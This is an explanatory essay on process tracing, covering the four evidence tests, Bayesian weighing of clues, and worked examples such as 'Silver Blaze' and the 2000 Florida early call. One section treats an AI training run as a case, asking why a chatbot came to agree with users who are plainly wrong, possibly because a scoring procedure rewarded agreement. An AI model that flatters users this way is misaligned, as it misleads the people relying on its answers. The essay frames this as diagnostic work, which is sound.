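# Process tracing: inferring causes from evidence inside a single case, from political history to AI training runs

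## The problem of explaining one outcome from one case

Process tracing is a family of methods for finding out why one outcome happened, using evidence from inside the episode that produced it. Political scientists and historians apply it to wars, revolutions, reforms and diplomatic crises. This is easy to confuse with finding out what a kind of cause does on average, but even a very good answer to that question may not explain why the outcome happened in a single case.

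Suppose a government allocates places on a job-training scheme by lottery. A year later, 60 per cent of the people who got a place have work, against 50 per cent of those who did not. The scheme raises employment by ten percentage points on average, and if the lottery was large and fair, we can trust that figure. But it doesn't tell us whether Maria, a participant who now has a job, got it because of the scheme. If the scheme never kept anyone out of work, then ten of every sixty employed participants have jobs because of it, and the chance that Maria is one of them is one in six. But perhaps the scheme helped some people and harmed others, by keeping them in a classroom while the vacancies filled up. The same two percentages would appear if, out of every hundred people, the scheme got fifty into work who would otherwise have been unemployed and kept forty out of work who would otherwise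 have had jobs. The chance would then be five in six. A bigger lottery would not narrow this range. Narrowing it takes evidence about Maria herself, such as who hired her, whether the employer asked about the certificate, and whether she had the offer before the course began.

Bennett writes in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* that even a correct average effect for a population may not explain any one member's outcome. Conversely, a convincing account of how Maria found work may not hold for the next participant.

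In this report, a case is the single bounded episode whose outcome someone wants to explain. Its boundaries are partly a matter of choice. López and Bowers (2025) observe in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing* that the French Revolution can be one case among revolutions, among things that happened in France, or among the events of 1789. A clue is a piece of evidence from inside the case that bears on a hypothesis about the outcome, such as a speech by Robespierre or the public tax accounts of 1781. A rival is an alternative explanation of the same outcome. Some rivals exclude one another, but others, such as a bad harvest and a bankrupt treasury, can both be true. The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case without the supposed cause.

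### The fundamental problem of causal inference

The counterfactual is where the trouble starts. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the trouble its usual name and a simple notation. Let u be a single unit, such as a pupil, a country or a room. Let t be the cause of interest and c the alternative to it, which is often just the absence of t. Let Y(u, t) be the outcome for that unit under t, and Y(u, c) the outcome for the same unit under c. Then the effect of t on u is the difference

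Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

The fundamental problem of causal inference is that nobody can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without a treatment. If a ten-year-old spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, we learn her test score after that programme, but not the score she would have had after a year of the standard one. The programme's effect on her is the difference between those two scores, so we cannot measure it directly.

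People still learn about causes, and Holland describes two ways around the problem. The scientific solution assumes that the unit stays the same over time and that one trial does not affect the next. For example, I flick a light switch on and off and conclude that the switch controls the light, which is reasonable unless the light was already flickering by itself. The statistical solution exposes some units to t and others to c, and estimates the average effect over the population instead of the effect on a single unit. Both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

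Neither solution is much help to a historian. The first fails because France had changed too much between 1780 and 1790 for the two years to count as two trials of the same case. The second answers a question about averages, while the historian wants to explain a single outcome. Holland thought statistics had most to offer on the effects of causes, and he wanted to shift attention there from the causes of effects. Process tracing looks for the causes of an effect within a single case.

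In *Causality and Causal Inference*, King, Keohane and Verba (1994) imagine an election in New York's Fourth Congressional District in which a sitting Democrat runs again. To define how much incumbency added to the Democratic vote, we go back to the start of the campaign and have the party nominate someone else. We hold everything fixed only up to the nomination. We do not give the replacement the incumbent's name recognition, because incumbency produces name recognition, and holding it fixed would hide part of the effect.

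Their other refinement concerns chance. If we could run the same election again with the same incumbent, the vote would come out slightly different, because of a gaffe in a debate or rain on polling day. So even a single district has two effects. The realized effect is the difference between the vote in this election and the vote in its counterfactual version. The mean effect is the difference between the averages over many reruns of each. A candidate who loses by two hundred votes may have lost because of the rain, even though rain makes hardly any difference to the average over reruns. Anyone explaining a single outcome needs to say which effect they mean.

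### Where process tracing came from

People have explained events from evidence about those events since at least Thucydides, and probably much longer, but the term "process tracing" is recent. According to Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, it arose in American cognitive psychology in the late 1960s or early 1970s, where it meant examining the intermediate steps of a person's thinking to learn which rules of thumb produced a decision. In 1979 Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, adopted the term for using evidence from within case studies to support historical explanations. Because George worked on political psychology, some readers thought the method suited only the decisions of individuals. He later made clear that it also applies to large structures, and it can be used to examine an economic theory about the order in which prices, wages and unrest move.

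George's wider project was to draw usable lessons from diplomatic history. George and Bennett describe a companion method, structured and focused comparison, in which researchers ask the same questions about every case of a phenomenon such as deterrence. One aim was to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy in a new crisis. This kind of comparison first requires a sound explanation of each case, which process tracing provides.

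*Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005) made the method standard. It defined process tracing as the use of histories, archives, interviews and similar sources to see whether the process a theory implies is evident in the case. It also introduced a popular illustration of the method. Fifty dominoes that were standing a moment ago now lie flat on a table. The first may have brought down the last through the forty-eight between them, someone may have bumped the table, or the wind may have blown them over. We did not see them fall, but we can ask whether anyone heard a run of clicks and look at which way the dominoes are lying.

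Bennett and Checkel later found a fault in the domino analogy. Each domino only passes on the push it receives, whereas real intermediate steps may amplify the push, dampen it or feed back on earlier steps. Outside forces may also affect the sequence as it unfolds. They therefore dropped "intervening variable" from the definition and referred instead to evidence on "processes, sequences, and conjunctures of events within a case", which researchers use to develop or test hypotheses about what caused the outcome.

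### How a clue differs from a row of data

A dataset records the same variables for every unit. In the job-training example, each row shows whether a person won a place and whether they have work. A single row shows almost nothing unless we compare it with the others, and deleting it barely changes the average.

Suppose we find an email in which Maria's employer tells a colleague that he picked her over another applicant because of the certificate. The dataset has no column for this, and we may have nothing comparable for anyone else in the scheme. But the email bears directly on why Maria has a job, and if it turned out to be forged, we might have to abandon the explanation. Methodologists call this kind of evidence a causal-process observation, in contrast to a data-set observation. Bennett and Checkel take the distinction from Henry Brady and David Collier.

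A clue's weight depends on how well it separates one explanation from another, so counting clues is a poor way to judge a case. A fifth witness who repeats what four have already said adds little, because by then we expect it whichever explanation is true. A clue about a different stage of the process can still surprise us. The four tests and Bayes' rule, which later sections cover, are two ways of judging weight more exactly.

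A clue need not be a cause of anything. Bennett and Checkel compare the best clues to the dye that a doctor injects before scanning a damaged heart. The dye does nothing to the heart, but it lets the doctor see how the damage has affected blood flow. Similarly, a minister's private diary can be the best evidence of the motive for going to war even if it had no influence on the decision.

### The objection from comparison

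*Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba, 1994) contains the best-known argument that a single observation, without comparison, cannot identify a causal effect. If two superpowers hold a summit and then cooperate, the summit may have caused the cooperation, or leaders who already trust each other may tend both to hold summits and to cooperate. One observation can't separate these two possible effects, just as one equation can't determine two unknowns. A single measurement may also be wrong, with no others to average it against. And even two countries alike in everything except the summit could end up differently by chance.

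A single case can contain many observations. King, Keohane and Verba recommend process tracing as a way to get more of them, by breaking a crisis into its separate decisions and treating each decision as a separate outcome. But they doubt that this will yield strong causal conclusions, since several mechanisms may operate at once and the sequence of events may not be enough to tell how much each contributed.

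I think the objection can be pressed further than that.

Each link in a traced chain is itself a causal claim. Saying that the summit produced the treaty by reassuring the president involves two claims, that the summit reassured the president and that the reassurance produced the treaty. Both depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is no easier to observe than it was for the original claim. Adding intermediate steps only adds more such claims. Bennett and Checkel, who defend the method, acknowledge this charge of infinite regress and concede that there is no infallible rule for deciding how detailed an explanation should be or how far back it should go.

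The objection is right about the links but less convincing about numbers. As López and Bowers point out, the fundamental problem does not concern how many cases or observations a researcher has. A thousand other summits would not show what would have happened without this one. A researcher could calculate an average from them, but would have to assume that this summit resembles the rest. Comparing cases therefore also requires inferring the counterfactual, and the question is which evidence best supports that inference.

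Evidence from inside a case can help researchers choose between rival explanations, because explanations that predict the same outcome often predict different events leading up to it. In King, Keohane and Verba's own example, states may cooperate because each expects the other to return the favour, because each fears the other's threats, or because they wanted the same thing all along. If they cooperated out of fear, the private minutes should contain talk of retaliation. If their interests coincided from the start, the minutes should show little bargaining. One set of minutes can therefore bear on all three explanations. The arithmetic of equations and unknowns doesn't account for this because it concerns the size of several effects, while the researcher here wants to know which of several explanations is true.

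Doctors reason in the same way. Bennett remarks that a doctor who suspects a rare illness after an unexpected test result orders another test on the same patient, and would be foolish to insist on testing the diagnosis on a different patient. *Case Studies and the Statistical Worldview* (2003), a review of *Designing Social Inquiry*, objects that the book's statistical outlook cannot explain why researchers sometimes treat a single case as important.

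Still, this reply only partly answers Holland. Process tracing helps researchers choose among explanations that somebody has already thought of, but it seldom shows how large an effect was. It also doesn't establish the counterfactual by itself. A run of clicks is good evidence that the dominoes knocked one another down, but it doesn't show whether a gust of wind would have flattened them a second later anyway. To conclude from how an outcome happened that it would not have happened otherwise, the researcher also needs the premise that no other cause would have produced it.

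How to judge the individual links also remains an open question. Wang (2026) proposes, as a partial solution, treating detailed features of an outcome as consequences of the supposed cause, given suitable background assumptions. If a gust and a push leave the dominoes lying in different patterns, the pattern would be such a feature.

### A training run as a case

A training run of an AI language model is also a case in this sense, and its outcome might be a chatbot that agrees with users who are plainly wrong. A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training, usually in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a vast body of documents, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment more probable. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with a much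 smaller set of requests paired with example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, labeled to show which is better. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, the software raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number, called the reward signal, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and keep a training log of data order, settings, rewards, losses (measures of error), sampled outputs and changes made by staff. The chatbot's tendency to agree could come from flattery in the pretraining documents, deference in the example answers, the preferences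 of whoever compared the pairs, a scoring procedure that gave higher scores to agreement, or some combination of these. Engineers can look for evidence in the checkpoints and the log, and unlike historians, they can also train again from a checkpoint with the suspected cause removed.

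## Four tests based on necessity and sufficiency

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposed sorting evidence by two properties, which he called certitude and uniqueness. Certitude is how sure we can be that the predicted evidence will turn up if the hypothesis is true. Uniqueness is whether the hypothesis is the only one that predicts that evidence. Combining the two properties gives four tests: hoop, smoking-gun, doubly decisive and straw-in-the-wind.

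Bennett later restated the tests in terms of necessity and sufficiency, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) slightly adapted his version. A hypothesis passes a test if the evidence matches its prediction. We ask whether passing is necessary for accepting the hypothesis, and whether it is sufficient.

One hypothesis in the job-training example is that Maria got her job because of the certificate she earned on the course. If the firm offered her the job before she enrolled, the hypothesis is false, so the date of the offer is a hoop test. A later date supports the hypothesis only slightly, since anyone hired after the course for any reason would pass too. The employer's email about picking her for the certificate is a smoking gun. Its absence would weaken the hypothesis only slightly, because employers rarely write down their reasons. If Maria brought up the course in her interview,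 this would be a straw in the wind, because it is slightly more likely if the certificate mattered but quite likely even if it didn't.

Doubly decisive tests are harder to find. Suppose the firm scores every applicant and always hires the highest scorer. The score sheet then shows whether Maria needed the certificate. She got 71 points, five of them for the certificate, and the runner-up got 68, so without it she would have had 66 and lost. If the runner-up had got 60, Maria would have won without it.

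Collier's table sets out what each result does to the hypothesis and to its rivals:

| Test | Is passing necessary? | Is passing sufficient? | If the hypothesis passes | If the hypothesis fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | No | No | It stays relevant but unconfirmed; rivals weaken slightly | It weakens slightly; rivals gain slightly |
| Hoop | Yes | No | It stays relevant but unconfirmed; rivals weaken somewhat | It is eliminated; rivals gain somewhat |
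| Smoking-gun | No | Yes | It is confirmed; rivals weaken substantially | It weakens somewhat; rivals gain somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | It is confirmed; rivals are eliminated | It is eliminated; rivals gain substantially |

In these tests, "necessary" and "sufficient" describe evidence and what we may conclude from it, not causes. For example, the claim that a drought was enough by itself to start a famine is about a sufficient cause, but we can still apply a hoop test to it, such as checking whether the drought came before the famine.

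### "Silver Blaze"

Collier's running example is an Arthur Conan Doyle story. John Straker, who trains the racehorse Silver Blaze, is dead with his skull shattered. The horse has vanished, and someone has drugged the stable boy who should have been guarding it. A prime suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable in search of betting tips. Collier treats each suspect as a hypothesis about who killed Straker: Simpson, Straker himself, or the horse.

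Simpson had a possible murder weapon, so he passes one hoop test, which only keeps him on the list of suspects. The blow was savage and Simpson is timid, but how we classify that clue depends on what we already believe about timid men. If we assume that a timid man could never strike such a blow, Simpson fails a hoop test and is ruled out. If we assume only that it would be out of character, the clue is a straw in the wind.

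The stable boy's supper was curried mutton, and the curry hid the taste of the opium. Only someone in Straker's household could have arranged for a curry that night. Collier counts this as a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the plot began in the household, and also as a hoop test that Simpson fails. The example usefully shows that one clue can be a different test for each hypothesis, but the curry doesn't justify ruling Simpson out as the killer. It is good evidence that he did not drug the boy, but it clears him of the killing only if the same person drugged the boy and killed Straker. In Holmes's own solution that is false, because Straker was behind the drugging and the horse killed him. The curry is consistent with Simpson having met Straker in the dark and hit him.

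The hypothesis that Straker killed himself fails a more convincing hoop test, because he could hardly have shattered his own skull with a violent blow.

Each piece of evidence against the horse is weaker. Straker was carrying a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about, which suggests another woman and money trouble, and so a motive for making the favorite lose. The dog did nothing the night the horse disappeared, which suggests that it knew the visitor. Both clues are straws in the wind. Straker also had an unusual surgical knife. It is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if it was extraordinary for a trainer to carry one, but only another straw in the wind if it was a little odd. Some sheep had gone lame, as they would have if Straker had practised the operation on them. Collier calls the lameness an auxiliary outcome because it was a side effect of the supposed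 plan but played no part in Straker's death.

Holmes concludes that Straker took the horse out at night to lame it, that the candle and the prick of the knife frightened it, and that it kicked him. No single clue establishes this, but Collier argues that together the clues amount to a doubly decisive test, because hoop tests eliminate the other two suspects and the straw-in-the-wind clues then point to the horse. He recommends this kind of elimination to political scientists, who seldom find a single doubly decisive clue and need ways to reach unexpected explanations.

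However, eliminating suspects identifies the culprit only if the list of suspects is complete. Collier's three hypotheses leave out another plausible suspect in Doyle's story, Silas Brown, who trains horses at a rival stable and turns out to be hiding Silver Blaze. Ruling out Simpson and Straker does not rule out Brown, so the case against the horse must depend more on the straw-in-the-wind evidence than Collier suggests.

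### The early call of Florida in 2000

On the night of the 2000 presidential election, American television networks wrongly announced that Al Gore had won Florida while people were still voting in the western Panhandle, a strongly Republican area that is an hour behind the rest of the state. John Lott used regression, a statistical technique for estimating how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay fixed, to argue that the news discouraged supporters of George W. Bush from voting and reduced his vote by at least 10,000. The political scientist Henry Brady replied with process tracing and found virtually no effect, as Collier (2011) recounts in *Teaching Process Tracing*.

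A simple hoop test shows how evidence from inside the case can bear on Lott's figure. For the announcement to cost Bush 10,000 votes, at least 10,000 of his supporters must still have been due to vote when it came. Consortium News put the announcement at about 7:50 p.m. Eastern time, ten minutes before the Panhandle polls closed. The blog Minor Thoughts, which argues that the broadcasts did hurt Bush, took its totals from the state's official returns. It counted 357,808 votes in the ten Panhandle counties on Central time, about 66 per cent of them for Bush and 31 per cent for Gore. The polls were open for twelve hours, or seventy-two periods of ten minutes. If people voted at a steady rate, then

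357,808 ÷ 72 ≈ 4,970 people voted in each period, and 0.66 × 4,970 ≈ 3,280 of them chose Bush.

So even if every Bush supporter due to vote in the last ten minutes had heard the news and gone home, Bush would have lost about a third as many votes as Lott claimed.

There is often a rush to vote after work, but for the claim of 10,000 lost votes to hold, the rush would have had to triple the average rate, and every one of those Bush supporters would have had to hear the news and give up. Many must already have been in line or on the road. Some of Gore's supporters may also have stayed away, thinking he had already won. If all the late voters had gone home, Bush's lead in these counties would have shrunk by about 1,740 votes, and if one in ten had, by about 174. This rough estimate is not Brady's, but it supports the same conclusion. The claim of 10,000 votes fails the test, although a claim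 of a few hundred would not.

Minor Thoughts also quotes a report that there was "practically no one the last 40 minutes" on election day. This doesn't support Lott, because news that broke ten minutes before closing time cannot have emptied a polling station half an hour earlier. If the report is accurate, something else was keeping people away. The blog blames misinformation from news anchors, and perhaps viewers had heard earlier in the evening that voting in Florida was over. That different hypothesis would face a much easier test, since about 19,700 Bush supporters would have been due to vote in the final hour and a loss of 10,000 would at least be possible. With this small change in wording, the hypothesis passes the hoop test it had failed.

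Clues can be numbers as well as diaries or emails. The evidence here consists of vote totals and opening hours, which count as clues because we can use them to work out who could still have been affected in this one election. They also put a rough ceiling on the size of the effect. Collier notes that if Brady took the question further, he would look for more evidence of this kind rather than build a quantitative dataset.

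### Showing that something happened and showing that it was a cause

The networks' early call of Florida is undisputed, but in much historical work the supposed cause is something like class solidarity or a change in public mood, and researchers need evidence that it existed at all. In *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, Mahoney (2012) therefore distinguishes between using the tests to help show that an event or condition occurred and using them to help show that it caused the outcome.

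One of his examples of the first job comes from Theda Skocpol's 1979 study of revolutions. Skocpol argued that strong solidarity in peasant villages helped cause the French Revolution, and that Prussia east of the Elbe lacked it. Nobody can observe village solidarity directly two centuries later, but peasants can hardly have it without some land and some independence from their landlords. East of the Elbe, Prussian peasants controlled tiny plots at most, and landlords supervised them closely. The hypothesis of strong solidarity therefore fails a hoop test there, while it passes in France. A smoking-gun test of existence relies on traces that could not otherwise be there. For example, the hundreds of thousands of records describing Abraham Lincoln's life would be very hard to explain if he had not existed.

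Each of these tests combines a fact from the case with a generalization from outside it. In the Prussian example, the fact is that peasants had little land and little freedom, and the generalization is that village solidarity requires more of both. If both are true, the conclusion follows logically, but if the generalization is false, the test is worthless however good the archives are. If the generalization holds only most of the time, Mahoney says, the test becomes a straw in the wind. For example, some scholars inferred from surveys that people in the Indian state of Kerala were ill unusually often. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen replied that what people report about their illnesses can be a very misleading guide to how ill they are. The surveys may have recorded people's answers accurately, but the generalization from reports to illness was too weak for a smoking-gun test.

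Showing causation requires a further step. Call the supposed cause X and the outcome Y. Mahoney's method is to find an intervening event or condition, M, whose link to Y is already well established, and then to examine the shorter link from X to M:

| Claim | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| X was necessary for Y | Find an M that was sufficient for Y. X must have been necessary for M. | Find an M that was necessary for Y. Show that X was necessary for M. |
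| X was sufficient for Y | Find an M that was necessary for Y. X must have been sufficient for M. | Find an M that was sufficient for Y. Show that X was sufficient for M. |

The example in the bottom right-hand cell is an autopsy. The knife wound was enough to sever the jugular vein, and a severed jugular vein is enough to kill, so the knife wound was enough to kill.

A hypothesis can fail a hoop test as well as pass it. Drèze and Sen considered whether progressive public policy was sufficient for the high status of women in Kerala. They thought that a long history of women outnumbering men had been necessary for reducing bias against women there. Policy could not account for that history, which had cultural roots, including a partly matrilineal system of inheritance. They concluded that policy was necessary but not sufficient.

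Barrington Moore's argument about English democracy shows how much a test can depend on the generalization behind it. In 1966 Moore claimed that parliamentary democracy in England depended on the enclosures of 1760 to 1832, in which landowners turned common land into private farms. He argued that the enclosures were necessary for destroying the traditional peasantry, and that destroying it was necessary for democracy. Mahoney classes this as a smoking-gun test, because the conclusion follows if both steps hold. English history can support the first step. The second comes from comparing other countries, such as Germany, Japan, Russia, China and India, where a powerful peasantry survived and the path Moore had in mind did not follow. India had held three general elections by 1966, and it fits the list only because Moore's claim concerns a democratic route to a modern society and he did not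 count India as modern.

The objection that one case cannot identify a cause therefore partly applies to tests like Moore's. The evidence comes from inside the case, but part of the argument relies on comparisons with other cases, and a handful of countries provides only weak evidence of what democracy requires.

Mahoney answers that many useful generalizations are close to platitudes. We don't need a survey of nations to know that peasants with no land and no freedom will struggle to organize. Researchers break a long causal story into short steps partly because the link between neighboring events is often obvious. But small doubts about each link add up. If a chain has ten links, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent.

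### What makes a test hard to pass

Van Evera wrote that passing a hoop test "still leaves the theory in limbo". Mahoney thinks this is true of easy hoop tests but not of hard ones, and he measures difficulty by how rare the required condition is.

In Drèze and Sen's example, if women in Kerala have high status, they should do well on literacy and survival, and they do. Women do this well in few Indian states, so a false hypothesis would probably have failed the test. The same test would be nearly worthless in Norway, where high female literacy is normal whatever women's status.

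Suppose women have high status in three of a country's thirty provinces, and all three have high female literacy. We want to know whether a particular province is one of the three. If twenty-seven provinces have high female literacy, a province that has it has a one in nine chance of being one of the three. If only four have it, the chance is three in four. Literacy is a hoop test in both cases, because a province without high literacy can't be one of the three, but passing is strong evidence only in the second case.

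Failing a smoking-gun test weakens a hypothesis only slightly if the evidence would have been rare anyway, but considerably if the evidence is common. Drèze and Sen doubted that people in Kerala ate too few calories, although they had no good data on food intake. Widespread severe undernutrition would have proved that people were eating too little. Such undernutrition was common across India and other poor countries, but Kerala had comparatively little. Mahoney counts this as a smoking-gun test that was easy to pass, so failing it is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

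A hard enough hoop test is thus almost a smoking gun, and an easy enough smoking-gun test is almost a hoop.

### Confirming one hypothesis without refuting another

According to Collier's table, passing a doubly decisive test eliminates the rivals. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing argues that this claim confuses two properties of evidence. Evidence is unique to a hypothesis if no rival predicts it. Two hypotheses contradict each other on a piece of evidence if they cannot both be right about it. Confirming one hypothesis refutes the other only if the two contradict each other.

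Maria's score sheet has this problem. It shows that she would have lost without the five points for her certificate. But suppose that her work experience earned her ten points. Without those she would have had 61 and would also have lost to the runner-up, who had 68. The sheet confirms that she needed the certificate, and so refutes the claim that she would have got the job without it, but it does not weaken the hypothesis about her experience.

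Rohlfing's main example is Daniel Ziblatt's study of nineteenth-century Germany, where electoral fraud was more common in areas where a few landowners held most of the land. Landowners may have taken over the local administration and used it to manipulate elections, or they may have used their social power to threaten the people who depended on them. Ziblatt found that one landowner, who headed his local administration, urged pub owners not to let pro-democracy parties meet in their rooms. This supports the first explanation, and the second does not predict it. But a landowner who pressured pub owners could also have threatened his farmhands, so each explanation needs its own evidence.

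Joseph Grieco's study of trade negotiations in the 1970s compares two theories. One holds that governments want to gain more than their partners do, and the other that they are satisfied with any gain, even if their partners gain more. Minutes showing that a government accepted a deal because it didn't care who gained more would both support the second theory and refute the first as an explanation of that decision.

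Rohlfing examines ten ways two hypotheses can share or differ in their causes, mechanisms and outcomes, and finds that only four allow a doubly decisive test. In addition to Van Evera's two questions, he would also ask whether the hypotheses exclude each other. Adding "only" to a hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because to show that control of the administration was the only route to fraud, a researcher would still have to look for the threats and find none. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted that rival hypotheses need not exclude each other and that the tests are more useful when researchers take this into account.

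### Tests as matters of degree

Collier warned from the start that his categories were a rule of thumb, and his treatment of the surgical knife shows why. Bennett takes a stricter view in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014), arguing that "necessary" and "sufficient" are too categorical because nobody should ever be completely certain that an explanation is true or false. An email could be forged, for example, or a clerk could misdate a letter.

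The four categories give no guidance when such errors matter most. Suppose the employer wrote in an email that he chose Maria for her certificate, but the offer letter is dated before the course began. If we read the table literally, the hypothesis is confirmed because it passed a smoking-gun test and eliminated because it failed a hoop test. To choose between these contradictory verdicts, we have to judge whether a misdated letter is more likely than a misleading email, which is a question of degree.

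Barrenechea and Mahoney (2019), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing*, reply by keeping set logic but dropping the sharp boundaries. They start from all the states of the world that are possible given what we know. Each piece of evidence rules some of them out, and we revise our beliefs based on what is left.

For example, suppose there are a hundred equally likely states of the world, and the hypothesis is true in twenty. The evidence exists in nineteen of those twenty, and in eight of the other eighty. If we find it, twenty-seven states remain, and the hypothesis is true in nineteen of them, or about 70 per cent. If we look properly and find nothing, seventy-three remain, and the hypothesis is true in just one. Failing this test is almost as damaging as failing a strict hoop test, while passing gives much more support than passing an ordinary hoop test would. If the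 evidence existed in seventy of the other eighty states instead of eight, passing would raise the probability of the hypothesis only from 20 per cent to about 21.

On this view, hoop tests and smoking-gun tests are zones in a continuous space, and a clue's position depends on how much it shrinks the sets. Researchers can also use the approach to ask how much difference a piece of evidence makes and how strongly they should have expected it. Barrenechea and Mahoney call this approach and weighing evidence with probabilities "two sides of the same coin" rather than alternatives.

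In principle, this deals with the conflict between the email and the letter, since neither document has to rule out every state of the world on the other side any longer. But somebody still has to decide that the hypothesis is true in twenty states out of a hundred and that the evidence exists in eight of the other eighty. Those figures are judgements of probability in another form, because nobody can count possible worlds the way we can count provinces with high literacy.

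## Weighing evidence with explicit probabilities

Bayesian process tracing makes such judgements of probability explicit. A researcher states how plausible each explanation seemed before she saw the evidence, and how probable each clue would be if each explanation were true. The rules of probability then determine how far she should change her mind.

Bennett has related process tracing to Bayesian reasoning since at least 2008, and his appendix to a 2015 collection on the method put numbers on a few illustrative clues. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), Tasha Fairfield, who studies the politics of taxation in Latin America, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, put numbers on all the main clues in a published case study.

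### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H₁ and H₂ be two rival hypotheses, E a clue, and I everything we knew beforehand. P(E | H₁, I) is the probability of the clue if H₁ is true, given what we already knew. Bayes' rule is then

P(H₁ | E, I) / P(H₂ | E, I) = [P(H₁ | I) / P(H₂ | I)] × [P(E | H₁, I) / P(E | H₂, I)].

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how much more plausible H₁ was than H₂ before we saw the clue. The second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, or how much more plausible H₁ is after seeing it. If the two hypotheses are the only possibilities, odds of 3 to 1 in favour of H₁ mean it has a probability of 75 per cent.

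We can use the rule to weigh Maria's email against her offer letter. Let H₁ be that the firm would not have hired her without the certificate, and H₂ that it would have hired her anyway for her experience. We start at even odds. Suppose the email has a probability of 0.2 under H₁ and 0.01 under H₂, where it would have to be misleading or forged. Finding it multiplies the odds in favor of H₁ by 20. Suppose an offer letter dated before the course has a probability of 0.05 under H₁, since somebody would have had to misdate it, and 0.5 under H₂. Finding that letter divides the odds by 10. The final odds are 2 to 1 in favor of H₁, which is a probability of about 67 per cent.

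Someone may object that clerks misdate far fewer than one letter in twenty. If the right figure is one in a hundred, the odds fall to 2 to 5, and the certificate hypothesis becomes the less likely of the two. The rule can't determine how often clerks misdate letters, but it shows that the conclusion depends on that rate.

### A probability for something that happened once

On the frequentist view, which underlies much of standard statistics, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. Maria got her job once, and either the certificate made the difference or it didn't, so on this view assigning a probability of two-thirds to a hypothesis about her makes little sense.

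Fairfield and Charman instead use "probability" to mean the degree of belief that it is rational to have in a statement, given the limited information available. Suppose a friend tosses a coin, covers it and peeks. For her the probability of heads is now one or zero, while for us it is still a half. Neither of us is mistaken, because we have different information. On this definition, the uncertainty is in our knowledge rather than in the event, so we can assign a probability to a unique event even if nobody can name a population from which it was drawn.

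The physicists Richard Cox and Edwin Jaynes gave this reading a mathematical basis. They showed that if we measure degrees of belief with numbers between zero and one and reason consistently, we must follow the standard rules of probability, from which Bayes' rule follows. Consistency requires, among other things, that learning the same facts in a different order lead to the same conclusion. Fairfield and Charman call this approach logical Bayesianism, in which two rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities. They contrast it with a psychological version that treats probabilities as informed opinion.

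That is a demanding ideal. The mathematics gives a historian rules for combining probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves, such as how likely a minister was to keep a diary. Fairfield and Charman accept that some subjectivity is inevitable in social science and describe their approach as something to aspire to.

Priors are an obvious source of subjectivity. In principle, Fairfield and Charman would give every hypothesis the same prior and then work through everything already known about the subject, clue by clue. Nobody can do this in practice, so they offer several substitutes. A researcher can choose priors that roughly reflect her background knowledge, use equal priors, try several sets, or report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. Before doing any of these, she should list all the hypotheses. Bennett's example came from Nina Tannenwald's study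 of why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, which considers deterrence, a lack of military usefulness, and a taboo as explanations. Bennett remarked that the three seemed equally plausible at first glance, which would imply a prior of one third for each, but he gave the taboo 40 per cent and the other two 60 per cent between them.

Different priors matter less when the evidence is strong. Fairfield and Charman's 2022 book, *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, reports an exercise with about 80 participants at a methods institute. They considered why President Pérez of Venezuela imposed harsh economic reforms after promising voters that he wouldn't. He may have concluded that the country needed them, or he may have hoped for kickbacks. The participants' initial views ranged from strongly favoring one explanation to strongly favoring the other. They then learned that Pérez had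 discovered how bad the economy was only after taking office, and that he had watched a friend's milder policies fail in Peru. Most ended up weakly preferring the first explanation. The exercise shows that people who start far apart can respond to a clue in the same direction, though not that they moved towards the truth, because nobody knows for certain what Pérez's motives were.

### The four tests in one continuous space

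Each of Van Evera's four tests corresponds to a pair of probabilities. In the table below, the hypothesis and its rival start at even odds, and the last two columns show the probability of the hypothesis after we look for the clue.

| Test | Probability of clue under the hypothesis | Probability of clue under the rival | If we find the clue | If we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
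| Smoking-gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For the hoop test, finding the clue gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and odds of 1.9 to 1 are a probability of 0.66. The probability of not finding it is 0.05 under the hypothesis and 0.5 under the rival, which gives odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of 0.09. The other rows work the same way.

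We can plot any clue as a point in a square, with its probability under the rival on the horizontal axis and its probability under the hypothesis on the vertical axis. A clue on the diagonal is equally likely under both, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Doubly decisive clues are in the top left corner, hoop tests are along the top edge, smoking guns are low on the left, and straws in the wind are close to the diagonal. No borders separate these regions. If we keep the hoop clue's probability under the hypothesis at 0.95 but lower its probability under the rival from 0.5 to 0.1, finding it raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.90. If we lower its probability under the rival to 0.01, the clue becomes doubly decisive.

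The names of the tests tend to hide the lower half of the square, where the evidence is more probable under the rival hypothesis. Suppose Maria's employer telephoned her course tutor. We might give the call a probability of 0.3 if he cared about the certificate, but 0.6 if he hired her because the tutor is an old friend. Finding a record of the call would then halve the odds on the certificate hypothesis, even though the call is consistent with it.

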